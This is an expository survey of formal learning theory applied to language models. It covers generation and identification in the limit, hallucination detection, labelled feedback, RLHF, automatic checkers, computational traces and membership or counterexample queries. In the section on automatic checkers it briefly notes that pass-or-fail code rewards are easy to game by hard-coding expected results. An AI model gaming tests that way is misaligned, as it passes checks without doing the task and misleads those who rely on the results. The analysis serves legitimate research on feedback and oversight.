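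Upper and lower density can be very different. Suppose the target is all positive whole numbers, and the generator outputs everything up to 10, skips to 1,000, outputs everything from there to 100,000, skips to 10 million, and so on. The share of numbers covered so far swings between about 1% and 99%, so the lower density is about 1% and the upper density about 99%. Lower density is the more demanding measure because long stretches of good coverage don't make up for long gaps.

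Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that stops making errors and still covers a positive share of the target. In a second paper, published late in 2025 on adversaries who list only part of the target, they raised the guaranteed share, measured as lower density, to one half for every countable class. No algorithm can do better, because the adversary and the generator take turns, and an adversary that always presents the first string neither has used takes at least half of the strings before the generator can output them.

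This doesn't conflict with the impossibility of breadth. Density counts the strings output during the whole process, whereas breadth requires the generator's range to be complete at every step from some point onward. In the class of integers and half-lines, a generator can output many negative numbers once the examples show that they are valid, even though it can never have all of them in its range.

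A generator can cover a large share of a language on average and still leave long holes. Suppose it covers half of all numbers but, after each power of ten, 10^k, skips the next k numbers. The holes are too rare to affect the density, but they become arbitrarily long. Two papers from 2026, *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore also use a stricter measure, the lower Banach density, which depends on the worst-covered long stretches anywhere in the order. It is zero in this example, and under this measure validity and breadth conflict again.

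Another option is to tolerate some errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) sets separate goals for precision, the share of outputs that are valid, and recall, the share of the target language that the generator covers. This is closer to how people judge real systems, which nobody expects to be free of errors.

### How many examples are enough?

Generation in the limit puts no bound on how many examples an algorithm may need, and the adversary can make Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm need arbitrarily many. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) defines two stronger goals. In uniform generation, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every target language in the class and every order of examples. In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the target but not on the order.

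Whether uniform generation is possible depends on the closure of the examples, which is the set of strings that belong to every candidate containing those examples. Any new string in the closure is certain to be valid. The closure dimension of a class is the largest number of distinct examples that fit some candidate but have a finite closure. If there is no largest number, the dimension is infinite. Li and colleagues proved that uniform generation is possible exactly when the dimension is finite, and that the number of distinct examples needed is then at most one more than the dimension.

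For example, suppose one language contains 1, 2, 3 and all even numbers above 3, and another contains 1, 2, 3 and all odd numbers above 3. After 1, 2 and 3 have appeared, both languages still fit and share no other number, so the generator can only guess. A fourth distinct example rules out one of the languages. The closure dimension is three, and four distinct examples are enough.

The collection made up of the integers and the half-lines has dimension zero, so a generator needs only one example, but a learner cannot identify the target however many examples it sees.

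The dimension is infinite for a class that Li and colleagues build from blocks of positive numbers: {1}, {2,3}, {4,5,6} and so on. Each block appears in two languages, once with all the negative even numbers and once with all the negative odd numbers. After showing a whole block, the adversary can still choose either language, and block length has no limit, so no fixed number of examples works for the whole class. Non-uniform generation is still possible, because if the target's block has d numbers, any d + 1 distinct examples must include a negative one, which shows whether to continue with negative even or negative odd numbers.

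Charikar and Pabbaraju, and independently Li and colleagues, proved that non-uniform generation is possible for every countable class of infinite languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm goes through the candidate languages that fit the examples, in order, and keeps the set of strings common to all those it has accepted. It skips any candidate that would make this set finite, then outputs a new string from the set.

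This algorithm needs information about whether the overlap between languages is infinite. Checking individual strings against the candidates can't provide it, and Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that no program limited to such checks can achieve non-uniform generation even for every pair of languages. The program should wait for d + 1 examples if two languages share only d strings, but look for a shared string right away if they share infinitely many. A program that can't distinguish these cases may search forever or make an avoidable mistake.

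### What an assistant has to do

An assistant doesn't need to identify the set of all acceptable answers, but it does need to respond to the question a user asks. A generator that produced an endless supply of excellent recipes wouldn't help someone who asked about tax law.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model prompting by having the adversary supply a prompt at every step. The generator must output a new string of the target language that begins with the prompt. They assume that prompts are robust, meaning every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. Under this assumption, for every countable class, an algorithm completes every prompt correctly from some step on, including prompts for which it has seen no examples. It finds the last critical language as before, then searches it for a new string that begins with the prompt.

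Many real prompts are not robust. For example, a prompt that asks for the product of 17 and 23, and only the number, has one acceptable answer. The same idea still works if the target contains a new continuation and the generator can tell which candidates contain one. The generator can then use the last critical language that contains a new continuation. Since the target contains one and eventually becomes critical, this language is either the target or a subset of it. However, checking individual strings may never reveal that a candidate has no continuation, so a program limited to such checks could search forever. Requiring new outputs also makes little sense for questions with one answer, because an assistant should repeat that answer whenever it is asked.

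A generator can answer unfamiliar questions only if the class of candidates connects the answers to different questions. Suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with two disjoint sets of possible acceptable answers, and every way of choosing one set per question is a candidate. Examples for one question then give no information about the others. For any fixed generator, there is a target for which it wrongly answers every question asked before an example answer to that question has appeared. The theorem doesn't apply because this class is uncountable.

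Li and colleagues use a different version, in which each example comes with the prompt it answers. Their generator only has to succeed on a prompt after seeing enough distinct examples for that prompt. This is a weaker guarantee for an assistant, since users often ask questions that are not in its training data.

Prompted generation is the closest of these goals to an assistant's task, and it is possible in principle without any feedback. But a generator can succeed by staying within a safe part of the target for each prompt. If the target counts "I don't know" as an acceptable reply to every question, endless rewordings of it satisfy the definition. To prevent this, developers would have to exclude such replies from the target or require some breadth. Breadth matters when someone wants ideas for a story, though a single good answer is enough for a question like the boiling point of water.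 Kalavasis and colleagues note that most of their results extend to prompts, so the limits on identification apply again if the generator must cover every acceptable answer.

The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors will stop. Until they do, a wrong output from the algorithm can belong to a candidate language that fits every example so far, so the examples alone give no reason to reject the output.

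## Do examples labelled as wrong remove the limit?

A learner that sees both correct and incorrect strings, truthfully labelled, can identify every countable class of languages. Gold proved this for the informant, an endless list on which every string eventually appears with a true "yes" or "no". *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in this general form. The proof's conditions are the ones to compare with human feedback.

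### The proof

The learner has a list of the candidate languages, L1, L2, L3 and so on. After each labelled string, it guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far.

Suppose the target first appears at place z. True labels never contradict it, so the learner never moves past place z. Each of the z − 1 languages before it differs from the target on at least one string. The informant eventually presents that string, and its label rules the language out. Because z − 1 is finite, all the earlier languages are eventually ruled out, and the learner names the target from then on.

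In the running example, let the list begin with N, the set of all natural numbers, followed by {0}, {0,1}, {0,1,2} and so on. The target is {0,1,2}.

| New item | Languages it rules out | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0, yes | none | N |
| 2, yes | {0} and {0,1} | N |
| 5, no | N and every finite set containing 5 | {0,1,2} |
| 1, yes | none | {0,1,2} |
| 3, no | {0,…,3} and {0,…,4} | {0,1,2} |

If the target is N, the first guess is right and no label contradicts it. If N instead came in 1,000th place, after the 999 smallest finite sets, the learner would reach it once a number above 998 appeared with a "yes". The learner never returns to a guess it has dropped, so with the target in place z it changes its guess at most z − 1 times. But there is no limit on how long the labels that force those changes can take to appear.

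Gold's adversary fails here because it can no longer keep two possibilities open. With a text, it could withhold c + 1 until the learner guessed {0,…,c}, but an informant must eventually label c + 1, whatever the learner guesses. Labelling it "no" commits the adversary to a finite set, and labelling it "yes" rules out {0,…,c}. The proof does not use tell-tale sets, because labels can refute guesses that are too large as well as those that are too small.

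### What the proof requires

The target language has to be on the list. If it isn't, every candidate differs from it on at least one string, so the labels eventually rule out each one and the learner moves down the list forever. The labels also have to be true, because a single false one makes the learner discard the target permanently.

The informant must eventually label every string or, at least, for each earlier candidate, one string on which it differs from the target. If the informant never labels the number 3, the learner cannot distinguish {0,1,2} from {0,1,2,3}. A person who stops after a finite number of labels may leave infinitely many such gaps.

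Finally, the class has to be countable, because the proof relies on only finitely many languages coming before the target. No other procedure avoids this condition. A learner is a fixed rule that turns each finite list of labelled strings into a guess. There are only countably many such lists, so the learner can guess only countably many languages, and an uncountable class contains languages that it never guesses. So if learners need not be computer programs, some learner can identify a class from an informant exactly when the class is countable.

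Uncountable classes arise when facts are independent, for example when there are infinitely many questions and the acceptable answers to each could be either of two sets. Labelling an answer to one question then gives no information about the others. If we keep only the candidates that some program can describe, the class becomes countable and the theorem applies, but the learner may still get any number of questions wrong before it settles.

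### What a program can learn from an informant

The procedure also has to check whether each candidate contains a given string, which a computer program can't always do. *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) tabulates Gold's results for learners that are programs. Such a learner can identify the class of primitive recursive languages from an informant. These are languages whose strings a program can check using only loops with a maximum number of repetitions set before each loop starts. They include all the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages. Even with an informant, a program cannot identify the class of all decidable languages, which includes every language for which some program can correctly determine whether any given string belongs to it.

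There are only countably many decidable languages, so Gold's proof gives a learner for them, but not one that a computer could run. As Pinker explains, a program can list grammars for all the primitive recursive languages and nothing else, but no program can do this for the decidable languages, because one can never be sure whether a given language is decidable.

A different kind of program would not succeed either. Suppose some program could identify every decidable language. An adversary labels the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in order. At any point it can consider two ways to continue:

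- it says "no" to every remaining number;
- it says "yes" to the next number and "no" to all the others.

The two continuations lead to different decidable languages, so the learner's current guess is wrong for at least one of them and must eventually change on that one. The adversary simulates the learner on both continuations until the guess changes on one, adopts the labels that produced the change, and starts again from there. Every round ends, so a program can compute all the labels, and the finished language is decidable. But the learner changes its guess in every round and never settles.

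*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) gives Gold's version of this result for functions, which is that no program can learn every computable function from a complete record of the function's inputs and outputs. But a program can learn every function computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The learner pairs each candidate program with a time limit and stops it when the time runs out, so every check finishes. Gold's computability limit therefore matters only when nothing bounds the time needed to check a string.

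### Detecting errors is as hard as naming the language

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the contrast between texts and informants to study hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In their setup, the target K is the set of all correct statements and belongs to a known countable class. G is the set of statements a language model can output, and it can be any set of strings.

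A detector receives a text for K, which contains only correct statements. At each step it may also check whether G contains each of finitely many strings. It then outputs a verdict on whether G lies entirely inside K, since a single false statement in G counts as hallucination. The detector succeeds if, for every target K, every order of the examples and every set G, its verdicts are all correct from some step on.

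Karbasi and colleagues proved that a class of languages has a successful detector exactly when a learner can identify the class from text. Their proof shows how to convert a detector into a learner and vice versa.

The detector passes every example to a learner and treats the learner's current guess as the true language. At step t, it checks the first t strings in some fixed order and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed language. The guess is eventually right, and after that the detector never raises a false alarm. If G contains a false statement, the detector eventually checks it and reports a hallucination at every step from then on.

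The other direction uses the detector to supply the missing "no" answers. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidate languages and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. It tests each one by running a copy of the detector with that candidate in place of G, and names the first that passes. A candidate listed before the target that lacks one of the target's strings is dropped when that string appears. One that contains all the target's strings plus others fails every test from some point on, because the extra strings are errors. The target eventually passes every time, so the learner settles on it.

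It follows that no detector works for the class made up of N and all the sets {0,…,c}. If a model can output every number, a detector would have to determine whether the target is finite, and it can't do that from correct examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, however, eventually generates only correct strings even for many classes that have no detector. A generator can choose strings that are correct under several candidate languages, but a detector has to judge whatever the system outputs.

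Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the model with the class of languages made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. They write that this class has no detector, which is a mistake, though it doesn't affect the theorem. Any language in the class that contains the number i also contains all the multiples of i, so {i} is a tell-tale set for the multiples of i. A learner can identify the target by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples, so by the theorem the class has a detector.

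The impossibility also depends on G being infinite. If G is finite, the detector can check the first t strings at step t and report a hallucination whenever one of them is in G but has not yet appeared among the examples. If every statement in G is correct, all of them eventually appear and the reports stop. If G contains a false statement, the reports continue because that statement never appears. Any system with a maximum answer length has a finite G, so this method would work in the limit for such a system. But the method would be useless in practice, because it would treat every true statement in G as an error until the examples contained it word for word.

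Karbasi and colleagues then give the detector an informant instead of a text. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string in G labelled "no", and never withdraws the report. If G lies inside K, no such string exists. Otherwise, G contains a string outside K, which eventually appears labelled "no". Detection therefore becomes possible for every countable class.

The detector never uses the list of candidates, so the proof also covers uncountable classes, which no learner can identify from labels. But the detector doesn't generalise at all. It catches an error only after it receives a label for that exact statement.

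### Does the theorem support training on human feedback?

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that reliable detection requires labelled errors, and that their results give theoretical support to RLHF. The first conclusion is too broad. Correct examples alone are not enough for classes without tell-tale sets, but a learner that knows enough about how the examples are distributed does not need labelled errors.

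The support for RLHF is also limited, because an informant's labels are complete, truthful and absolute. Human annotators label a finite number of answers, sometimes wrongly, and in RLHF they usually only compare answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, whether it can cope with false labels, and what other kinds of feedback could achieve. Their theorem shows that information about errors can do what no number of correct examples can, but it doesn't establish whether RLHF collects enough of that information.

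A reward model also differs from the detector in the theorem because it has to score answers that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a language model's internal states using sentences marked as correct or incorrect. The classifier performed much better than methods based on the probabilities of the model's outputs. Such a classifier is useful because it generalises from a limited set of labelled sentences to new ones, and the theorem doesn't explain how.

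The error rates of models trained on feedback don't test the theorem either, since it concerns whether a detector could establish that a system ever makes a false statement, not how often it does so. Such rates can also depend heavily on how willing a model is to say it doesn't know. Suppose a test reports, of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. One model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers 5 wrongly and declines 5. A second answers 20 correctly, answers 8 wrongly and declines 72. The first has a rate of 50% and the second 10%, although the first makes fewer false statements. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

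A difference in error rate between two models would not show what labelled errors contribute, because the models may also differ in size, data and training methods. An experiment that varied only the labels would measure their practical value, but it would use a finite number of labels, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Automatic checkers as a source of labels

Software can sometimes supply labels in place of people. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, ranks learning tasks by the quality of their feedback, on a scale with five levels:

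- **None:** different hypotheses produce identical observations.
- **Adversarial:** the target shifts in response to what the learner does.
- **Noisy:** each observation is unreliable, but enough of them can distinguish the hypotheses.
- **Indirect:** the evidence eventually refutes wrong hypotheses but never confirms a right one.
- **Direct:** a procedure can check every output immediately and with certainty.

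Human ratings fit the noisy level at best. Zhao puts compilation, type checking and formal proof checking at the direct level, and program testing one level lower. These checks come closer to an informant than human annotators do, because a developer can run them on as many outputs as the available computing power allows. But each check labels outputs by whether they belong to a particular language, which may not be the one people want the model to learn.

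| Source of the label | What a "no" establishes | What a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | This judge rejected the answer | This judge accepted the answer |
| Unit tests, if correct | The program fails at least one of the chosen cases | The program passes the chosen cases |
| Compiler or type checker | The program breaks a rule of the programming language | The program follows the rules, whatever it computes |
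| Proof checker | This proof is invalid, though the statement may be true | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a program should double any number, and the tests check only that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. A program that raises 2 to the power of its input passes both tests, but it turns 3 into 8 instead of 6. If we take a pass as a "yes" label for membership in the target language and a failure as a "no", the "no" labels are true but some of the "yes" labels are false. A learner that relies on these labels can settle on a language that is too large, which is the same error that a text cannot correct. Further tests would remove this mistake, but no finite set of tests rules out every mistake of this kind.

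A proof checker is a perfect informant for the language of valid proofs in its formal system. The checker is itself a program that decides which strings belong to that language, so the language is already identified. The hard part is finding a proof of a given statement, a search problem that Gold's theorem doesn't cover. People also have to translate the statement into formal language correctly, since the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

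In the limit, one true yes-or-no label per string is enough, but practical training also depends on how much information each label carries. Zhao points out that a pass-or-fail reward carries a single bit, doesn't show where a program went wrong, and is easy to game by hard-coding the expected results. A compiler's error message can identify the faulty line, which an informant's yes-or-no labels don't do.

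Zhao argues that differences in feedback explain why machine learning has progressed more reliably on code than on most reinforcement learning problems. This is only partly an argument for labelled errors, because Zhao attributes most of the progress to training on existing programs, which are positive examples with strict and repetitive structure, and regards pass-or-fail rewards as a much weaker signal. Zhao also notes that recent reasoning models did well on code and mathematics by combining this kind of pretraining with reinforcement learning and automatic verification.

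### Showing the computation instead of the errors

Gold's excluded classes can also become learnable without labelled errors. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) uses only correct examples but attaches to each one a trace, the steps by which a machine accepts it. This is an idealised version of training on worked solutions. For a finite automaton, the simple kind of machine that recognises a regular language, the trace is the sequence of states the machine passes through as it reads the string. For a Turing machine, a general model of a computer, each step of the trace also includes the contents of the memory and the machine's reading position.

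With complete and accurate traces, a learner can identify every language that a Turing machine can recognise. The reason is easiest to see for finite automata. A finite automaton has finitely many states and moves, and every move that helps to accept some string eventually appears in a trace. The learner can guess the machine made up of the moves seen so far, with the last state of each trace as an accepting state. Once all the useful moves have appeared, this machine accepts exactly the target language.

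Gold's adversary has to keep enlarging a finite language without revealing whether the target is infinite, and traces prevent this. If a machine has ten states, any string of ten or more symbols takes it through some state twice, and the trace shows the loop. The learner can then infer that the machine accepts arbitrarily long strings. The adversary would need a machine with infinitely many states to avoid ever showing a loop.

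The same method works for Turing machines, because they also follow a finite table of rules. A program can use it to identify any language that a Turing machine recognises. These languages include all the decidable ones and more. No program can identify all decidable languages from an informant, so traces are more powerful than labels in this respect. But the method relies on accurate traces, and Peng and colleagues found that the amount of corruption a learner can tolerate varies with the type of language.

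Source code comments and textbook explanations don't record the steps of any such machine. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, therefore define traces from the language itself. They label each initial part of a string, starting with the empty one, with what they call a colour. They proved that for an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to make every countable class identifiable from correct examples. The learner must know how each candidate language would colour its strings.

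The colour is the number of symbols that could come next in some string of the language, plus one if the part read so far is already a complete string of the language. The class discussed earlier contains the set of all non-empty strings of a's and, for each k, the set of those with length 1 to k. If the longest permitted string is aaa, the colours for aaa are 1, 2, 2, 1. If every length is permitted, they are 1, 2, 2, 2. The learner can conclude from the final 1 that the language contains no string longer than aaa, which examples without colours could never establish.

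Marking each initial part only as in or out of the language would not be enough here, because the marks for aaa are "out, in, in, in" in both cases. The useful information in Charikar and colleagues' scheme is about continuations that the language doesn't allow. To choose the colours for the set of acceptable answers, an annotator would have to know which beginnings can never lead to an acceptable answer, which is already knowledge about errors.

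## Is a limited amount of feedback enough, and who must choose the questions?

Gold's informant eventually labels every string, but people can label only some, so somebody has to choose which. If the learner chooses, each request is called a membership query, and a truthful teacher answers "yes" if the string belongs to the target language and "no" if it doesn't.

People who judge a chatbot's outputs provide something similar, since a correct verdict on an output also answers a question about it. *Language Generation with Feedback* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2026) studies both arrangements. In one, the generator learns after each output whether it made a mistake. In the other, it can ask about any string, so it can test a doubtful one before outputting it. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues) combines random correct examples with a source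 of verdicts that identifies some strings as clearly invalid.

### Endless questions

A learner that can ask one question at every step can identify every countable class. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) give a simple procedure in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*. The learner puts all possible strings in a fixed order and asks about the next one at each step. It then follows Gold's procedure for an informant and names the first candidate language that agrees with everything it knows. To keep the work finite, it considers only the first t candidates at step t.

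In the running example with {0,1,2} as the target, four questions, about 0, 1, 2 and 3, are enough.

The procedure works because the answers together form a complete informant. But the learner now controls the order of the labels, so the number of steps it needs depends on the target, not on how the adversary arranges the text. The questions don't depend on earlier answers, so anyone could choose them, provided that every string is eventually asked about.

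The learner can't safely stop asking, however, because no finite run of "yes" answers distinguishes N from the larger finite sets.

### A bounded number of questions

Bai and colleagues also considered a generator that may ask at most a fixed number i of questions. They proved that whenever such a generator succeeds on a class, another generator succeeds on the same class without asking any questions. This holds for every class, countable or not.

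The second generator answers the questions itself. At each step, it replays the first generator's run from the beginning, using the examples seen so far. When the first generator asks about a string, the second answers "yes" if the string has already appeared in the text and "no" otherwise. It then outputs whatever the first would output after those answers.

Suppose the first generator begins by asking about 10. It then asks about 20 if the answer is "yes" and about 5 if the answer is "no". All three numbers belong to the target, and the text presents them in the order 5, 10, 20.

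| Numbers seen, of these three | Answer about 10 | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 5 | no |
| 5 | no | 5 | yes |
| 5, 10 | yes | 20 | no |
| 5, 10, 20 | yes | 20 | yes |

The first question is the same in every replay, because it depends only on the examples that came before it. Its answer can change only once, from "no" to "yes". After that answer settles, the second question stays the same too, and its answer can change only once more. Two questions allow at most three changes, as in the table, and i questions allow at most 2^i − 1. The final answers are all true, because a string in the target eventually appears in the text and turns a simulated "no" into a "yes". Once the answers settle, the second generator does exactly what the first would do with a real teacher.

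Bai and colleagues state this theorem only for generation. Its extension to identification is an inference from their proof, with one change: the replayed learner names a language instead of outputting a string. Once the simulated answers are true and have stopped changing, the learner makes the same guesses it would make with a real teacher, so its guesses settle on the target. Any class that a learner can identify with a bounded number of membership queries can therefore be identified from text alone. The same reasoning applies to a learner that has no fixed query limit but always stops asking eventually.

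So the class made up of N and all the sets {0,…,c} remains unlearnable even with a billion questions, because the learner doesn't know where to ask. If the target is {0,…,c}, only a question about a number above c can show that the target isn't N, and the learner doesn't know c. It could ask about a number far larger than any it has seen in the text, but some other finite target contains that number too.

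The argument is even simpler for a fixed set of labels. Suppose annotators label a million strings, selected by a rule that doesn't depend on the target, and the learner also receives an unlimited text. A learner without the annotators' labels can start by labeling all million strings as wrong, then change the label of each one that appears in the text. After finitely many changes, it has the same labels the annotators would have supplied.

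A finite set of labels may still be useful in practice. The string that would replace a label may take a very long time to appear in the text, and most correct sentences are too rare to appear in any real corpus. The theorem also requires a text for the same language that the labels describe, and pretraining data is not a text for the language of acceptable answers. An insult can appear in the training data without being an acceptable reply, so waiting for strings to appear can't replace people's judgements of them. The theorem does show that a limited number of yes-or-no answers can't make up for the lack of negative examples in an otherwise perfect text.

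### Negative examples from a teacher

Wrong strings don't help the learner much unless someone chooses them well. Jain and Kinber's survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (2007) reports a theorem by Shinohara about a learner that receives a text and at least n arbitrary strings from outside the target. If every language in a class lacks at least n strings, such a learner can identify the class only if it is identifiable from text alone. For example, suppose the possible strings in the running example include the negative integers. A source could provide a thousand true "no" labels, all for negative integers, without helping the learner tell whether the target was N or {0,1,2}.

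A teacher who knows the target can do far better with a single string. For the target {0,…,c}, the teacher gives c + 1 as a negative example. The learner guesses N until it sees a negative example, then guesses the set of natural numbers below the smallest one it has seen. This works even if the teacher adds other true negative examples. If the target is N, there are no negative examples, so the learner keeps its first guess, which is correct.

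This doesn't contradict the theorem about bounded queries, because the teacher's choice of string carries information that the label alone does not. In an extreme case, also described in the survey, Baliga, Case and Jain found that two carefully selected negative examples let a program identify every language that any program can list. The teacher uses the examples to encode a program that lists the target, which is not what we usually mean by learning from mistakes.

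To make such codes harder to use, they required the learner to succeed even when other true negative examples accompany the selected ones. Under this requirement, each increase in the number of examples the teacher may select makes more classes learnable. If the teacher can select any finite number, the learner can identify exactly the classes it could identify from a full informant.

### One counterexample against a billion questions

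A teacher can also respond to the learner's mistakes. The learner states its current guess, and the teacher either gives a counterexample (a string in the guess but outside the target) or reports that there is none. Angluin calls this a subset query because the learner asks whether its guess is a subset of the target.

In the running example, the learner guesses N. If the teacher reports that there is no counterexample, the target is N. If the teacher replies with 7, the target is one of {0}, {0,1} and so on up to {0,…,6}. Once N is ruled out, the learner can identify the target from the text alone. A single reply is therefore enough here, whereas no bounded number of membership queries would be.

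The teacher has to judge only one string to answer a membership query, but has to know that every natural number is in the target to report that N has no counterexample. A teacher who can only check numbers one at a time will find a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the teacher will search forever without being able to report this.

However, the learner doesn't need the teacher to finish searching for counterexamples. Jain and Kinber (2008), in *Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, proved that learners can identify the same classes when counterexamples arrive after an arbitrarily long but finite delay. In the running example, the learner can keep guessing N until a counterexample arrives. If none ever does, the guess was right. The learner may need only one correction, but the teacher has to keep looking for it indefinitely. That search is an endless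 series of membership queries, which the teacher makes instead of the learner.

Jain and Kinber showed that the teacher doesn't need to supply the string either. A learner can identify the same classes if the teacher says only that the guess contains some error.

With counterexamples, a program can identify every indexed family. An indexed family is a list of languages for which one program can decide whether any string belongs to any language on the list. The learner can guess the first language on the list that contains all the examples and none of the counterexamples so far. If the guess lacks a string of the target language, that string eventually appears in the text, and if the guess contains a string outside the target, the teacher gives a counterexample. Outside the indexed families, a program can identify some classes from an informant but not from a text and counterexamples.

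Counterexamples can also make learning quicker. For example, a learner with only a text can identify every set that contains all natural numbers except one, but there is no limit on how often it may have to change its guess. With counterexamples, it guesses the set of all natural numbers, receives the missing number in reply, and changes its guess once. In the 2007 survey, Jain and Kinber report classes for which n − 1 changes are enough with counterexamples, while a learner with an informant may need as many as 2^n − 2. An informant provides more information in total, but the order in which it arrives doesn't depend on the learner's current mistake.

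The teacher's choice of counterexample also affects how many times the learner changes its guess. In the running example, the smallest number outside {0,…,c} is c + 1, which identifies the target immediately. A teacher who can give any counterexample might give a million when the target is {0,1,2}, and the learner could then change its guess many more times. A learner can identify the same classes with either kind of teacher.

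A more serious limitation arises if the teacher checks only small strings. Suppose the teacher gives a counterexample only if it is no larger than the largest example seen so far. If the target is {0,…,c} and the learner guesses N, every counterexample is larger than c but no example is, so the teacher never gives one. The learner then has only the text and cannot identify the class. Jain and Kinber proved that this restriction makes no difference for classes of infinite languages, where the examples eventually grow larger than any particular error. People who check an assistant only on short, familiar tasks could similarly miss failures on longer ones.

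Besides subset queries, a learner could ask other questions about whole languages, such as whether its guess equals the target or contains it. Jain and Kinber (2006), in *Learning Languages from Positive Data and a Finite Number of Queries*, found that one or two queries of one such type can sometimes help a learner more than any bounded number of another. So we can infer little about how much a learner could have learned from feedback from how often people gave it, unless we also know what each reply establishes.

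### What questions add to generation

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually succeeds on every countable class of infinite languages without feedback. For these classes, questions can only help it succeed sooner or in a better way.

Charikar and Pabbaraju asked when a generator that can make one membership query per step can succeed uniformly, meaning that the same number of examples is enough for every language in the class. They defined the generation-feedback dimension of a class. Uniform generation with feedback is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. The closure dimension plays the same role for generation without queries.

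In the class built from blocks of positive numbers, described earlier, one question can replace an unlimited number of examples. Without feedback, no fixed number of examples is enough to reveal whether a block comes with the negative even numbers or the negative odd ones. A generator that can ask questions only has to ask whether −2 is in the language. If the answer is "yes", it outputs negative even numbers, and otherwise it outputs negative odd ones. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' theorem on bounded queries, which concerns whether a generator eventually succeeds, not how soon.

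For some countable classes, no fixed number of steps is enough to guarantee success, even if the generator can ask a question at every step. One example is the class of all sets that lack only finitely many natural numbers. An adversary can answer "no" to every question about a number it hasn't yet shown. At any step chosen in advance, the generator's output is then either a number that has already received a "no" or one that the adversary can still leave out of the target. However, the generator would succeed in the limit, without asking any questions, by outputting larger and larger numbers.

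Endless queries make a bigger difference for uncountable classes. Bai and colleagues give an example whose languages are sets of integers of two types:

- sets that contain every integer from some natural number upwards, plus any other integers;
- sets that contain every negative integer, plus any other integers.

No generator succeeds on this class from examples alone. The adversary starts listing 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the generator must eventually output a new positive number, since the target might contain no negative ones. The adversary then leaves that number out of the target, presents −1, and continues with numbers larger than any used so far. Repeating this produces a language that contains all the negative integers but lacks infinitely many of the generator's outputs.

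With queries, a generator can succeed on this class by using a list of candidate sets. The list starts with the set of all negative integers, followed by the integers from 0 upwards, from 1 upwards, and so on. The generator asks about every integer in turn and uses the first set on the list that contains no integer with a "no". This works because every target fully contains at least one of these sets, and a "no" eventually rules out any earlier set that the target doesn't fully contain.

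This is an instance of a general theorem in *Language Generation with Feedback* about generators that name an infinite set of strings at each step instead of a single string. With infinitely many membership queries, such a generator succeeds exactly when there is a countable list of infinite sets such that every language in the class contains at least one of them. The sets on the list don't have to be languages in the class, but a countable class can serve as its own list. The class of all infinite sets of natural numbers has no such list, because for any countable list of infinite sets we can construct an infinite set that leaves out a member of each. So no generator of this kind can learn to generate from that class, even if it can ask questions forever.

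For classes that have such a list, feedback on whether the generator's own outputs are correct is enough. The generator takes the first set on the list and outputs its strings in order, skipping any that have appeared as examples. After each mistake, it moves to the next set. It makes only finitely many mistakes before it reaches a set that lies entirely inside the target. The generator uses the examples only to avoid repeating them. This helps explain why, as Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues also showed, generation with feedback remains possible however many wrong strings the adversary mixes into the examples.

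### Knowing when to stop training

A generator that succeeds in the limit may keep changing the set of strings it draws on, even after every set it chooses is valid. But developers eventually have to stop training and release one version of a model. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two stricter goals for generators that name an infinite set at each step.

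A generator is stable if its set eventually stops changing and lies inside the target. It is certifiable if it also announces, at some point, that its current set is valid. It may announce this only when the set lies inside every candidate language that fits everything the generator has seen.

Mansouri and colleagues proved that whenever a generator can succeed with endless membership queries, some generator can do so stably. The procedure with the list of safe sets is already stable, because it only moves forward along the list and makes finitely many moves. Without queries, no generator is stable on the class that contains N and every set lacking exactly one natural number, although the class is countable and so has a generator that succeeds in the limit. With queries, the generator can use N until some number receives a "no", and then use the set that lacks only that number.

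Certification is harder. If N is not a candidate, the generator in this last example can announce success as soon as one number receives a "no", because only one candidate remains. If N is a candidate and also the target, every answer is "yes". After any finite number of answers, the target could still be missing any number the generator hasn't seen or asked about. Only the finitely many numbers it has seen or received a "yes" for are certain to be valid, so it can never certify an infinite set.

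A generator may be unable to certify its output even when a learner could identify the target from text alone. Mansouri and colleagues construct a class of languages from two separate lists of strings, a₁, a₂, a₃, … and m₁, m₂, m₃, …. One language contains all the a's and no m's. Each of the others replaces one of the a's with the m of the same number, for example a₃ with m₃. A learner can guess the language of all the a's until an m appears, and then name the language that contains that m. It identifies every target and changes its guess at most once. But if the target is the language of all the a's, the learner is right from the first step and no one who sees only the examples and answers can ever establish this, because no finite number of them excludes all the other languages.

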